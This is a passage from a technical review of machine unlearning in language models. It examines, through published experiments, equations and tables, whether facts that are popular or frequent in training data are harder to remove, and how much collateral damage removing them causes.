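Adam could in principle cancel this fading too, by scaling the shrinking gradients back up. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW, the variant they used, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, but NPO was still more stable than gradient ascent in their experiments. A likely reason is that Adam's running average covers many past steps, so in a short run the divisor still reflects the larger gradients from earlier steps.

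Fan and colleagues argue that NPO gives too little weight to strongly memorised items, because a higher original probability lowers $r$. This is true when two facts have the same current probability. If both are at 0.50, a fact that started at 0.99 has a weight of 0.67, while one that started at 0.70 has a weight of 0.83. At the start of unlearning, however, both have a weight of 1, so any difference in how strongly NPO pushes on their logits comes entirely from the factor $1-p$.

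### Many wordings, many routes

A model trained on many wordings of a fact may be able to produce it from many different prompts, and unlearning usually covers only a few of those prompts. Making "Paris" unlikely after "What is the capital of France?" might leave it likely after "The French parliament meets in".

Suppose $k$ routes lead to a fact and unlearning blocks each independently with probability $q$. The chance that at least one route survives is $1-q^k$. With $q = 0.9$, the chance is 10 per cent for one route, 41 per cent for five and 88 per cent for twenty.

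*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising keywords can revive knowledge that a model has supposedly forgotten. This suggests that some routes to that knowledge survive unlearning, but it is not evidence that popular facts have more of them.

The weak point of the redundancy argument is its assumption that different prompts draw on independently stored information, since they may lead to the same information. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. Llama-2-7B learned the facts better from paraphrases, giving the right answer an average probability of 0.68 in new wordings, compared with 0.47 after single descriptions. Yet unlearning worked better on the models trained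 on paraphrases, contrary to the redundancy argument.

Varied wordings may lead a model to form a single representation of a fact, which many prompts then use. If so, unlearning any one wording would weaken them all. This would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wordings make stored facts easier to use.

Wu and colleagues' result is good evidence that more wordings of a fact need not mean more independent routes to it. But they used only three paraphrases in fine-tuning and did not test pretrained knowledge, so very popular facts, which can appear in millions of web passages, could still have many routes.

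### Connections to other facts

A popular entity takes part in many facts, so changing one of them may disturb others. A small gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ on a forget fact $f$ changes the log-probability of a retained fact $r$ by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_r \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_r \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_f$$

When the dot product is positive, the same changes to the weights would make both facts more probable, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Wang and colleagues use such dot products to measure how an unlearning method affects the forget set and the rest of a model's knowledge. If 1,000 retained facts overlapped with the fact about Paris and only ten overlapped equally strongly with the one about Oranjestad, removing the Paris fact would do a hundred times as much total damage per step.

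However, the model also assigns high probability to many other facts about a popular entity, which partly protects them. For one-token answers, each gradient in the formula contains a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that gradient's own answer. Other things being equal, a step therefore affects a retained answer with probability 0.99 one-thirtieth as much as one with probability 0.70. Removing the fact about Paris should mainly damage lesser-known facts about France, and a retain test made up of famous facts could miss the damage.

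A fact's connections to other facts can also make it harder to remove when unlearning includes a retain loss. If the fact and the retained facts depend on the same weights, the retain loss may restore part of what the forget loss removed.

Wu and colleagues found a related effect with facts that appear in the same text. One of their texts describes a fictional man, Richard Perry, who was born in Maryland, works as an airline pilot and has a son called Reid. After a model was trained on such texts, removing a single fact was much harder if the model had to keep others from the same text. Unlearning worked better when the forget set covered whole texts.

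This effect doesn't necessarily make popular facts harder to remove. A popular fact appears in many different contexts, while all of a model's training text about an obscure person may come from one page. The obscure facts could therefore be more closely tied to one another than popular facts are.

Some collateral damage is unrelated to such connections. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* attributes part of it to methods that penalise every token in the forget text, including common words that appear in all kinds of text. Wang and colleagues found that gradient ascent had its largest effects in the earlier layers, which they associate with general knowledge. Such damage could occur whichever fact an experimenter removes. Supporting the connectedness argument therefore requires evidence that removing a popular fact harms related knowledge more than unrelated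 knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also point out that overlap does not make damage inevitable. Unless the gradients of the forget and retained examples point in exactly the same direction, some change to the weights should lower performance on the forget examples without lowering it on the retained ones. None of the forget losses they examined achieved this overall, so the damage may partly reflect the limits of current methods.

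### Rare facts as isolated exceptions

The last argument concerns how a model stores rare facts. Vitaly Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a learner may need to memorise unusual examples. Many kinds of example appear only once or twice in a dataset, but together they can make up a large share of it. A learner that sees one only once cannot tell whether it is an error or the only sample of a kind that will come up again. Ignoring all such examples would reduce accuracy on the kinds that do.

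If a capital appears only once in a corpus, a model has to memorise its name from that one example, because it can't infer the name from other capitals. If a tenth of all questions concerned facts like this, a model that discarded them could answer only about 90 per cent of the questions correctly, apart from lucky guesses.

Feldman's argument explains why a model stores exceptions, but not where it stores them. The claim that they are easier to remove needs the further assumption that each has its own place in the weights. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, analyse a simplified image classifier in which this separation is explicit. In shortened notation, its weights are

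$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{w}_0 + a\,\boldsymbol{\varphi} + \sum_i b_i\,\boldsymbol{\xi}_i$$

where $\mathbf{w}_0$ is the starting point, $\boldsymbol{\varphi}$ is the pattern that identifies a class and $\boldsymbol{\xi}_i$ is the random background of image $i$. If the classifier recognises an image only by its background, setting $b_i$ to zero removes that image and leaves the general pattern alone. Random backgrounds with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the change hardly affects other images. A rare fact stored in this way would be easy to remove cleanly.

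Tang and Khanna rank images by Feldman's memorisation score, a measure like counterfactual memorisation, and treat the highly memorised images as difficult to unlearn. But they find that deliberately overfitting the forget set, while limiting the effect on other data, can help to remove it completely. Storing an example separately could therefore help with removal, but strong memorisation could still make removal hard.

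Highly memorised images may be hard to unlearn partly because unlearning is judged against a classifier retrained without the image. That classifier would usually get a highly memorised image wrong, so unlearning has to change the answer, whereas it would still get an ordinary image right, leaving little to change. Facts are only loosely comparable, because making a language model forget the capital of France means changing its answer even though the fact is common. Language models may also store rare facts in weights they use for much else, in which case removing those facts would affect other things the model does.

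### Predictions for the experiments

The table assumes that popular and rare facts receive the same number of unlearning steps with the same settings. If an experimenter instead continues until both groups are equally forgotten, the more resistant group needs more steps, which can cause extra damage.

| Argument | Resistance | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Weak starting signal, gradient ascent | Popular facts hold out longer, then fall abruptly; Adam may remove much of the difference when the two groups are in separate runs | Higher for rare facts, because the strong push starts sooner and continues after they have gone |
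| Weak starting signal, NPO | Popular facts hold out longer, then fall more gently | Smaller difference, because the push fades after the fall |
| Redundancy | Higher for popular facts, mainly in wordings that unlearning did not cover; no extra resistance if the wordings share one representation | No direct prediction |
| Connectedness | Higher for popular facts when a retain loss protects related knowledge | Higher for popular facts, mainly among related facts that the model holds less firmly |
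| Isolated exceptions | Lower for rare facts if the model stores them separately; higher if they behave like Tang and Khanna's highly memorised images | Lower for rare facts if the model stores them separately |

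## Removing planted facts whose frequency is known

Researchers also use invented facts to study removal. They apply the same unlearning procedure to frequent and rare facts and compare what is left. Frequent facts usually survive better, but the difference may not show up on the questions used for unlearning, and its size depends on how well the model knows the facts it is supposed to keep.

### Biographies shown ten times as often

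Krishnan and colleagues trained four models built like GPT-2, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birthday, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The models also trained on questions about only half of the people, such as "Which company did Natalie Schneider work for?"

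| Group | Share of people | Biographies in training | Questions in training | Role in unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-count | 16.7% | Ten times the normal number | No | Facts to remove in one set of runs |
| Low-count | 16.7% | Normal number | No | Facts to remove in the other set |
| Retain | 50% | Normal number | Yes | Facts to keep |
| Utility | 16.6% | Normal number | No | Check for collateral damage |

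The questions about the retain group taught the models the question format. To answer questions about anyone else, the models had to use what they had learned from the biographies. By the end of training, they scored about 99 per cent at completing biographies and about 80 per cent on the unseen questions. The high-count group had improved faster, but the low-count group had nearly caught up. The two groups therefore had similar scores when unlearning began, although similar ROUGE-L scores can hide differences in the underlying probabilities.

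Krishnan and colleagues then removed one attribute at a time, such as the employer, mainly with gradient difference and SimNPO. They used only the questions and answers, not the biographies. When they removed employers from the 20-million-parameter model with gradient difference, the score on the target questions fell below 20 per cent for both groups, and the two curves were similar. But the model could still complete many of the biographies, and its score on this task was about 20 points higher for the high-count group than the low-count group.

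On the questions alone, frequency appeared to make no difference. That result fits the redundancy argument, which predicts that popular facts resist removal mainly in wordings that unlearning did not cover. The argument about weak starting signals predicts that frequent facts should also take longer to remove when tested on the questions, which the similar curves don't support. But the models had never trained on these questions, so they may have been about equally confident in their answers for both groups.

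The result does not prove that frequent facts are stored along more routes. A biography prompt includes the sentences before the missing detail, so it gives the model more clues than a question does. Each fact may have had a single stored association, which unlearning weakened in both groups but left just strong enough in the high-count group to pass the easier biography test. The high-count people were also described in more varied wording, because a program chose new sentence templates for each extra biography. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of variety.

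Some of the loss was in facts that unlearning was meant to leave intact. Scores for people in the utility group fell by about 25 per cent on questions and 10 per cent on biographies, while the retain group's score stayed above 99 per cent. The model was trained on the retain group's questions throughout unlearning, so that group's score was a poor guide to the damage elsewhere.

### Larger models and refusal training

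Models of every size retained more of the biographies in the high-count group, with both gradient difference and SimNPO. The larger models lost more on the target questions but less on the matching biographies. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that fully erasing information becomes harder as models grow.

The settings also changed with model size, which makes this trend hard to interpret. The learning rate was 0.0002 and the retain weight was 20 for the two smaller models, compared with 0.00008 and 25 for the two larger ones. The lower learning rate and higher retain weight could by themselves have preserved more of the biographies. They would not easily explain why the larger models also did worse on the target questions, so model size may still matter. The comparison between high-count and low-count people is more reliable because both groups had the same settings within each model.

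Refusal training produced no such frequency effect. The models learned to answer "I don't know" to the target questions, but their biography completion stayed at or above 98 per cent in both groups. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorised this reply, which had not appeared in their earlier training. Refusal training removed almost nothing from the biographies, so the results could not show whether frequent ones were harder to remove.

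### Frequent compared with what?

The high-count people appeared ten times as often as the people the model was meant to remember. Wu and colleagues found that this kind of imbalance matters. They compared one wording per fact with three, and also fine-tuned models on data in which only the facts to be removed, or only those to be kept, had three wordings.

They measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention at different strengths of unlearning. They divided each knowledge score by its starting value, plotted what was retained against what was forgotten, and took the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means the target knowledge and the knowledge meant to be kept decline at the same rate, and higher scores mean more selective removal. The next table gives their results for gradient ascent with one unlearning text per fact. The first two columns of scores are for the facts about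 invented people, and the last is for an extended version of TOFU.

| Facts with three wordings in training | Llama-2-7B, invented people | Gemma-2-2B, invented people | Llama-2-7B, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Only those to be removed | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Only those to be kept | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Target facts were harder to remove selectively when only they had extra wordings, although the difference on TOFU was tiny. The disadvantage disappeared when every fact had extra wordings. Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern with task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model to overfit the target facts and then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

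Facts with three wordings also had three times as many training texts, so this is partly an experiment on frequency. It suggests that selective removal depends more on a fact's frequency relative to that of the retained knowledge than on its frequency alone. This may be because extra exposure makes the model more confident of both retained and target facts, which protects both.

Better protection of retained knowledge could explain why unlearning works better on models trained on paraphrases throughout, the result that counted against the redundancy argument. The target facts may have become no easier to remove. For Gemma, paraphrasing only the target facts lowered the score by 0.05, and paraphrasing only the retained facts raised it by 0.12. The combined gain of 0.07 is close to the 0.06 observed when all facts were paraphrased. The two effects also add up on TOFU.

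The separate effects do not add up in the same way for Llama-2-7B on the invented people. Paraphrasing only the target facts lowered the score by 0.06 and paraphrasing only the retained facts left it unchanged, but paraphrasing both raised it by 0.01. These results are compatible with the idea that varied wordings lead a model to form a single representation of each fact, although the differences are small.

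A direct test would be to give everyone in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment ten times as many biographies. The high-count group's advantage should then shrink if it depends on the contrast with other people, but remain if it depends on the absolute number of biographies.

The Hubble models from Wei and colleagues would be well suited to testing how a fact's frequency affects its removal. In their own unlearning test, Wei and colleagues target half of the texts planted 256 times and keep the other half, so the two sets are equally frequent. But because every target has 256 copies, the test can't show whether frequency makes a difference. Repeating it with texts planted 16 or 64 times would allow that comparison.

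### Deleting facts about well-connected entities

In *The Curse of Popularity*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024) used invented worlds of 200 entities and 50 relations to test whether connections to other facts increase collateral damage. They defined an entity's popularity as its degree, the number of links it has to other entities.

They built worlds from two kinds of random graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of entities has the same chance of being linked, so most entities have similar numbers of links. In a Barabási–Albert graph, a few entities have very many links and most have few, which is closer to real networks. Every entity and relation had five names, and each sentence consisted of three words naming the subject, relation and object. After training on a fifth of the possible sentences, models with 6, 12 or 24 layers were correct on about 99 per cent of the full set,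 including sentences they had not seen.

To delete a fact, Takahashi and colleagues used ROME, a method for editing individual facts in a model. It changed the answer to a special entity that stood for "deleted". ROME makes this change in the weight matrix $W$ of one layer:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Here $k_*$ is the layer's input for the fact being edited, $C$ summarises the inputs the layer normally receives, and $\Lambda$ is a vector that determines the new answer. The layer's output for any other fact, with input $k$, changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1} k)$. The edit therefore most affects facts whose inputs resemble that of the deleted fact. These likely include other facts about the same subject.

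The researchers deleted one fact at a time and measured how much the model's accuracy fell across all facts.

| Model | Similar degrees: correlation of degree with damage | Similar degrees: largest loss | Unequal degrees: correlation of degree with damage | Unequal degrees: largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 0.21 | 0.20 points | 0.93 | 0.60 points |
| 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.20 points | 0.99 | 1.08 points |
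| 24 layers | 0.30 | 0.21 points | 0.75 | 1.13 points |

In the world with unequal degrees, deleting facts about highly connected entities clearly did more damage. Takahashi and colleagues call the side effects "catastrophic", but the worst deletion lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the average drop was below 0.1 points in both worlds. They acknowledge that the effect is small but argue it could be considerable in a real model, which stores far more knowledge.

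This does not follow if most of the damage falls on other facts about the same subject. Suppose every deletion breaks a tenth of the subject's other facts. A subject with 100 other facts would lose ten, and a subject with ten would lose one. Total damage would then be almost proportional to the subject's degree, even though every fact was equally vulnerable. In a model with far more knowledge, those ten facts would be a smaller share of the total. Dividing the damage by the subject's degree would show whether popularity also makes each fact more vulnerable.

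Nearly all entities in the other world have similar degrees, so differences in degree can't explain much of the variation in damage. Connections may still matter there despite the weak correlations.

The experiment supports a limited version of the connectedness argument, in which deleting a fact about an entity with many connections can do more total damage. It provides no evidence on whether facts about such entities are harder to remove, because Takahashi and colleagues did not compare how completely ROME removed facts about popular and obscure entities. They recommend that future researchers check for traces of the deleted knowledge. ROME also differs from the unlearning losses because it changes one layer in a single calculated step, whereas they are used to train the whole model against a forget set.

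### Repeated sentences and random strings

Text can be repeated often in training data without being connected to other knowledge. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) planted two kinds of text in the training data of a translation model with 220 million parameters. One kind was ordinary pairs of English and German sentences, and the other was random strings of ten letters and digits, unrelated to the rest of the data. For each kind, they planted one set of 512 items once, another set ten times and a third set 100 times.

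They then took one set at a time and ran gradient ascent over its 512 items for 16 steps, without a retain loss. To measure what was left, they compared the model's loss $L$ on each item $x$ with its losses on $n$ texts $r_j$ that it had never seen:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{L(x)}{L(x)+L(r_j)}$$

If $x$ is as surprising to the model as the unseen texts, $g$ is about 0.5. If the loss on $x$ is a third of the loss on each unseen text, $g$ is 0.25. The researchers' main measure, generalised exposure, compares $g$ in the unlearned model with $g$ in a reference model that never trained on the planted items:

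$$\text{exposure}(x) = \log \mathbb{E}[g_{\text{reference}}(x)] - \log \mathbb{E}[g_{\text{unlearned}}(x)]$$

A positive value means the model still assigns the item a higher probability than the reference model does. A negative value means unlearning has gone too far and made the item less probable than it would be under a model that had never seen it.

Before unlearning, ordinary sentences with more copies had higher exposure. During unlearning, their exposure fell quickly, but so did the quality of the model's translations. The random strings took more steps to remove, and after one pass the model still assigned them higher probability than unseen strings. However, removing them harmed its translations much less.

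Baluta and colleagues attribute the difference to spillover. When they unlearned ordinary sentences, exposure also fell for similar training sentences they had not targeted. It hardly changed for similar sentences the model had never trained on, so the model was losing what it had learned about related training examples. This probably also explains why the targets themselves disappeared so fast, since each unlearning step on one sentence also helped to remove others like it.

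To check whether the choice of sentences explained the results, the researchers trained a second model with the groups swapped, so that sentences planted 100 times in the first model appeared only once in the second. The overall patterns stayed the same. The effect of a sentence's difficulty on its removal is less clear. Baluta and colleagues say when introducing their experiments that removing more difficult examples does more harm, but their detailed results show slightly better trade-offs for the harder sentences.

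Removing the random strings did little harm, as expected if a model stores rare facts as isolated exceptions, but they were not easy to remove. The experiment also covers text with many copies and almost no connections, a combination that is uncommon among popular facts. Such text is more like a leaked phone number that many websites have copied than the capital of France. Because the planted items were texts to reproduce or translate, the results are about memorised sequences and may not carry over to factual recall.

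### Two meanings of "highly memorised"

Research on image classifiers at first seems to contradict the finding that frequent facts resist removal. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) found that most unlearning methods had more difficulty with highly memorised images. By their measure, these are mostly atypical images, such as mislabelled ones. If frequent facts are like typical images, they should therefore be easy to unlearn.

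Zhao and colleagues scored each image by counterfactual memorisation, with a correct label as the measure of performance. They selected the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 with the highest and the 3,000 closest to 0.5, and applied several unlearning methods to each set. They judged the results against a classifier retrained without the forget set:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-d_{\text{forget}})(1-d_{\text{retain}})(1-d_{\text{test}})$$

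Each $d$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained classifiers on one set of images. A score of 1 means the two are equally accurate on all three sets. For images with low memorisation scores, the original classifier scored well without any unlearning, because the retrained one also labelled them correctly.

The same thing happens when a fact appears in many copies. Suppose that 1,000 pages state a fact and a model trained on all of them gives the right answer with a probability of 0.99. Removing one page leaves 999, so the probability stays at 0.99 and that page's memorisation score is zero, even though the model has learned the fact very well. The next table compares this fact with one that the model learned from the only page that states it. The probabilities are illustrative.

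| | Fact on 1,000 pages | Fact on one page |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after training on every page | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Probability without one of the pages | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Score for that page | 0 | 0.69 |
| Probability without any page stating the fact | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Score for all the pages together | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The rare fact has the higher score when the experimenter removes one page, but the frequent fact has the higher score when the experimenter removes all the pages. Counterfactual memorisation normally describes a single training example, while the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove may come from all the examples together.

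The planted biographies in Hubble follow this pattern. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, each extra copy added about 0.038 to the measure of exposure between one and four copies, about 0.020 between four and 16, and about 0.002 between 16 and 64. At 256 copies, the memory is as strong as the test can measure, but removing one copy would have no visible effect.

The two kinds of experiment also define success differently. Zhao and colleagues want the unlearned classifier to behave like a retrained one. If their forget set contained just one of the 1,000 pages, a model retrained without that page would still know the fact. A method that erased the fact completely would have a $d_{\text{forget}}$ close to 1 and a score close to 0. Krishnan and colleagues would count that as success, because they want the model to lose the fact.

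This difference may also explain why two methods in the image study showed the opposite trend. These methods train the classifier to give forget-set images new labels. They did worst on the least memorised images, which they made the classifier get wrong although a retrained classifier would have got them right. If the goal were to remove a fact, those errors would count as progress. The reversed trend is therefore no reason to expect refusal training, which also teaches a new answer, to work better on rare facts than on popular ones.

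Zhao and colleagues also found that all their methods did worse when the classifier represented the forget and retain images in similar ways. The representations of the forget sets with low, medium and high memorisation scores all overlapped heavily with those of the retain images, so removing atypical images does not guarantee that collateral damage will be limited.

If the forget set includes every page that states the frequent fact, the apparent contradiction disappears. A model retrained without those pages would no longer reproduce the fact, unless the fact could be inferred from other text, so an unlearning method would have to change the original model a lot to match the retrained one. Zhao and colleagues' result would then suggest that the frequent fact is hard to remove, as frequent facts were in Krishnan and colleagues' biographies. Zhao and colleagues did not test groups of copies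 or language models, so this conclusion extends their argument beyond their experiments.

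## Removing real facts of different popularity

Researchers cannot change how often a real fact appeared in the training text of a finished model. To test whether popular facts are harder to remove, they have to choose facts that are already common or rare, apply the same unlearning procedure to each group and compare what remains. The groups then differ in more than frequency. In particular, the model usually knows the popular facts much better before unlearning.

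Krishnan and colleagues ran one such experiment on OLMo-7B. Borisiuk and colleagues ran two more, on their benchmarks UNLamb and DUET. The same four researchers wrote both benchmark papers and used much the same methods, so those two experiments are not independent tests.

| | OLMo experiment | UNLamb | DUET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMo-7B | LLaMA-3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters; Gemma-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B; Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B as checks |
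| Facts | Capitals, book authors, mixed relations | 11,600 questions from PopQA | 28,600 questions; main runs use 9,600 about cities |
| Basis of the popularity label | Co-occurrences in the training corpus | Page views of the subject | Sitelinks of subject and object |
| Training on the facts before removal | None | All models, on the whole set | One version of each model, but not the other |
| Facts removed in one run | Up to 100 | 582, 1,160 or 1,750 | 482 in the main runs |
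| Methods | Gradient difference, SimNPO, refusal training | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO |
| Main result | Rare facts fall further at a similar loss of other abilities | In the 8-billion-parameter model, popular facts fall further under gradient ascent and NPO, rare facts under gradient difference and RMU | In LLaMA, rare facts fall further without the extra training and popular facts fall further with it |

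### Capitals, authors and mixed facts in OLMo-7B

Krishnan and colleagues split each dataset into thirds by co-occurrence count. They removed either frequent or rare facts and used the middle third as the retain set. For books and mixed questions, they took 100 facts from each group. The groups of capitals are probably smaller, since a third of the world's countries and territories comes to fewer than 100. The median counts were as follows:

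| Dataset | Rare facts | Retained facts | Frequent facts | Frequent count divided by rare count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed relations (ZSRE) | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Books | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 | 172 |

"Rare" means something different in each row. The median rare capital has about 40 times as many co-occurrences as the median rare book. It also has more than any retained fact in the mixed set, where the highest count is 2,103. None of the rare books or mixed facts has a count below 101, so these comparisons are between very common facts and moderately common ones. They provide little evidence about private details that appear in a corpus only a few times.

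The forget loss $\ell_f$ was one of three: gradient ascent, SimNPO or refusal training. Krishnan and colleagues added ordinary training on the retained facts, which turns gradient ascent into gradient difference, and on the wording of all the questions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_f(y_f \mid x_f) + \alpha\big[\ell(y_r \mid x_r) + \ell(x_r)\big] + \delta\,\ell(x_f)$$

Here $x_f$ and $y_f$ are a question and answer from the forget set, $x_r$ and $y_r$ are a question and answer from the retain set, and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. The last term is there because "What is the capital of France?" is still a normal English sentence even if the model should no longer know the answer. The weights $\alpha$ and $\delta$ were 5 or 10. Workable settings were hard to find, and the model collapsed more often than it forgot the right facts. The researchers used the same settings for frequent and rare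 facts within each dataset and method, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

Krishnan and colleagues tested forgetting in two ways. They asked reworded questions and scored the answers with ROUGE-L. They also showed the model each question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. For the same loss of other abilities, scores on the reworded questions usually fell less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Where the scores for frequent facts did fall as far, the true-or-false score stayed at 99 per cent or more. They report that rare facts ended lower on both tests in all their OLMo experiments.

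This is the most direct evidence that facts seen often in pretraining are harder to unlearn. However, the results appear mainly as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to state. The curves for the target facts are also relative to their starting values. If OLMo-7B knew only some of the rare books, for example, the curve for rare books would depend on fewer facts than the curve for popular ones.

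Every target pair in the true-or-false test is correct, so a model that always preferred "True" would get full marks even if it had retained none of the facts. Adding wrong pairs, such as China and Shanghai, would expose this. One of the ten worked examples in the prompt also wrongly labels "No" as a false answer to whether sharks are mammals. The test still picked up a difference between the groups, but a score of 99 per cent is weak evidence that the model retains a fact.

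The mixed questions are harder to interpret than the capitals or books. Several of the most frequent ones ask for a continent, and "Africa" is an easy guess for Mozambique or Libya. Many of the rare ones ask for the publisher of a video game, which is much harder to guess. A model that had lost both the frequent and the rare facts would therefore still do better on the frequent ones. The capitals and books avoid this problem because all the facts in each set share one relation.

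In both runs, the retained facts also lie between the two groups in frequency. The median frequent capital is about nine times as common as the median retained one, which is about 41 times as common as the median rare one. Wu and colleagues found that giving only the target facts extra wordings made selective removal harder, so the OLMo result may depend partly on the difference in frequency between target and retained facts. Repeating the experiment with frequent facts as the retain set in both runs would test rare and frequent targets against the same kind of retained facts.

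To measure the loss of other abilities, Krishnan and colleagues used general question-answering tasks, facts about the world from TOFU, and short versions of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a text. Scores for written answers declined during unlearning, while multiple-choice scores did not, so the comparison at equal loss depends on the written answers. The researchers also kept the target answers out of these tests, which prevents leakage but excludes closely related questions, such as others whose answer is Paris.

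### Popular facts after extra training

UNLamb also tests related facts, but Borisiuk and colleagues first trained each model on all 11,600 of the benchmark's questions for five epochs, or passes through the data. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L score from 0.536 to 0.999 on the most popular 15 per cent of facts and from 0.051 to 0.973 on the least popular 15 per cent. The extra training accounts for about 46 per cent of the final score on popular facts and 95 per cent on rare ones, so most of the rare knowledge that the researchers then removed probably came from this training.

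The paper describes UNLamb as a test of organically acquired knowledge rather than of the effects of fine-tuning. That is true of the source of the questions, but not of this procedure. Comparing rare and popular facts here also partly compares newly taught facts with facts the model already knew.

For both steps, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them:

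$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ is an original weight matrix, $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension and $a$ is a scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 32$, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 260,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. Unlearning took two epochs.

The next table gives the ROUGE-L scores after the 8-billion-parameter model unlearned the most or least popular 10 per cent of facts. The retained facts are the 80 per cent in neither group.

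| Method | Rare facts | Retained after removing rare facts | Popular facts | Retained after removing popular facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Scores on popular facts fell much further than scores on less popular facts under gradient ascent and NPO, and removing popular facts also caused more collateral damage. Scores on popular facts fell less under RMU and hardly changed under gradient difference. The conclusion that popular facts are harder to remove is therefore based on the results for RMU and gradient difference, and on the collateral damage under gradient ascent and NPO.

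After gradient ascent, the model still scored 0.633 on the rare facts. The original model had scored only 0.051 on the rarest 15 per cent before the extra training, so unlearning had not undone that training. On popular facts, the model scored 0.191 after gradient ascent, well below the original model's 0.536. The procedure had therefore suppressed answers that the original model could already give, although some of that drop may come from general damage.

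After gradient ascent on popular facts, the model lost more than half its score on the retained facts, but its scores on broad tests fell much less. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.670 to 0.659, and the HellaSwag score fell from 0.788 to 0.749. The model was trained on the retained facts in the same LoRA training as the targets, so some of the apparent collateral damage may be the loss of recently trained answers, not of older knowledge.

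#### Holding out, then falling abruptly

The size of the forget set affects whether the scores for popular or rare facts fall further. Borisiuk and colleagues used the same number of epochs for every size, so larger forget sets should also have meant more training steps. When they targeted 5, 10 and 15 per cent of the facts with gradient difference, popular facts scored 1.000, 0.998 and 0.183, while rare facts scored 0.915, 0.852 and 0.454. With gradient ascent, popular facts fell below rare ones earlier, at 10 per cent. Popular facts scored 0.993, 0.191 and 0.000, and rare facts scored 0.905, 0.633 and 0.000.

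This resembles the prediction that confident answers last longer and then fall abruptly, because unlearning pushes on them only weakly at first. But that argument does not explain why popular facts end up with lower scores than rare ones. The larger forget sets also include different facts, so the three scores do not track the same facts over time.

One result contradicts the researchers' statement that popular facts consistently need more aggressive settings. When they removed 15 per cent of the facts by gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate tested, the popular facts had fallen to 0.499 while the rare ones were still at 0.941. Doubling the learning rate brought both groups, and the retained facts, close to zero. Every run used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much of this pattern would recur.

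The results also depend on the weight of the retain loss in gradient difference. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the score on popular facts from 0.23 to 0.98, but the score on rare ones only from 0.71 to 0.82. At a weight of 0.3, the retained score was 0.94 in both runs, while popular facts scored 0.68 and rare ones 0.77. So a comparison at equal retained knowledge can also give the opposite result to the OLMo experiment.

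#### Facts that share a subject or an answer

If popular facts have more connections to other knowledge, removing them should mainly damage related facts. Borisiuk and colleagues tested this by separately scoring retained questions that shared an answer or a subject with the forget set. After gradient ascent on the popular facts, the model scored 0.409 on the retained facts overall. It scored 0.318 on questions with a shared subject and 0.564 on those with a shared answer, so the damage was worse than average for shared subjects but milder for shared answers.

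The result for shared subjects is less informative than it looks. UNLamb ranks facts by subject, so nearly all the facts about a very popular subject should be in the forget set, with at most a few tied facts at the cut-off left out. Yet each shared-subject test contains roughly 200 questions, most likely because many of them concern different things with the same name, such as a film and an unrelated novel. If so, the tests measure confusion over names as much as damage to knowledge about one subject.

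#### Smaller models and Gemma

Borisiuk and colleagues also conclude that popularity has a greater effect in larger models. This conclusion is hard to judge because their extra training worked much less well on the smaller models. Before unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 0.211 on the rare facts, 0.816 on the popular ones and 0.341 on the retained ones. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.160, 0.456 and 0.129. These models had little knowledge of the rare facts to lose, so the comparison across sizes partly reflects how well each model had learned the facts.

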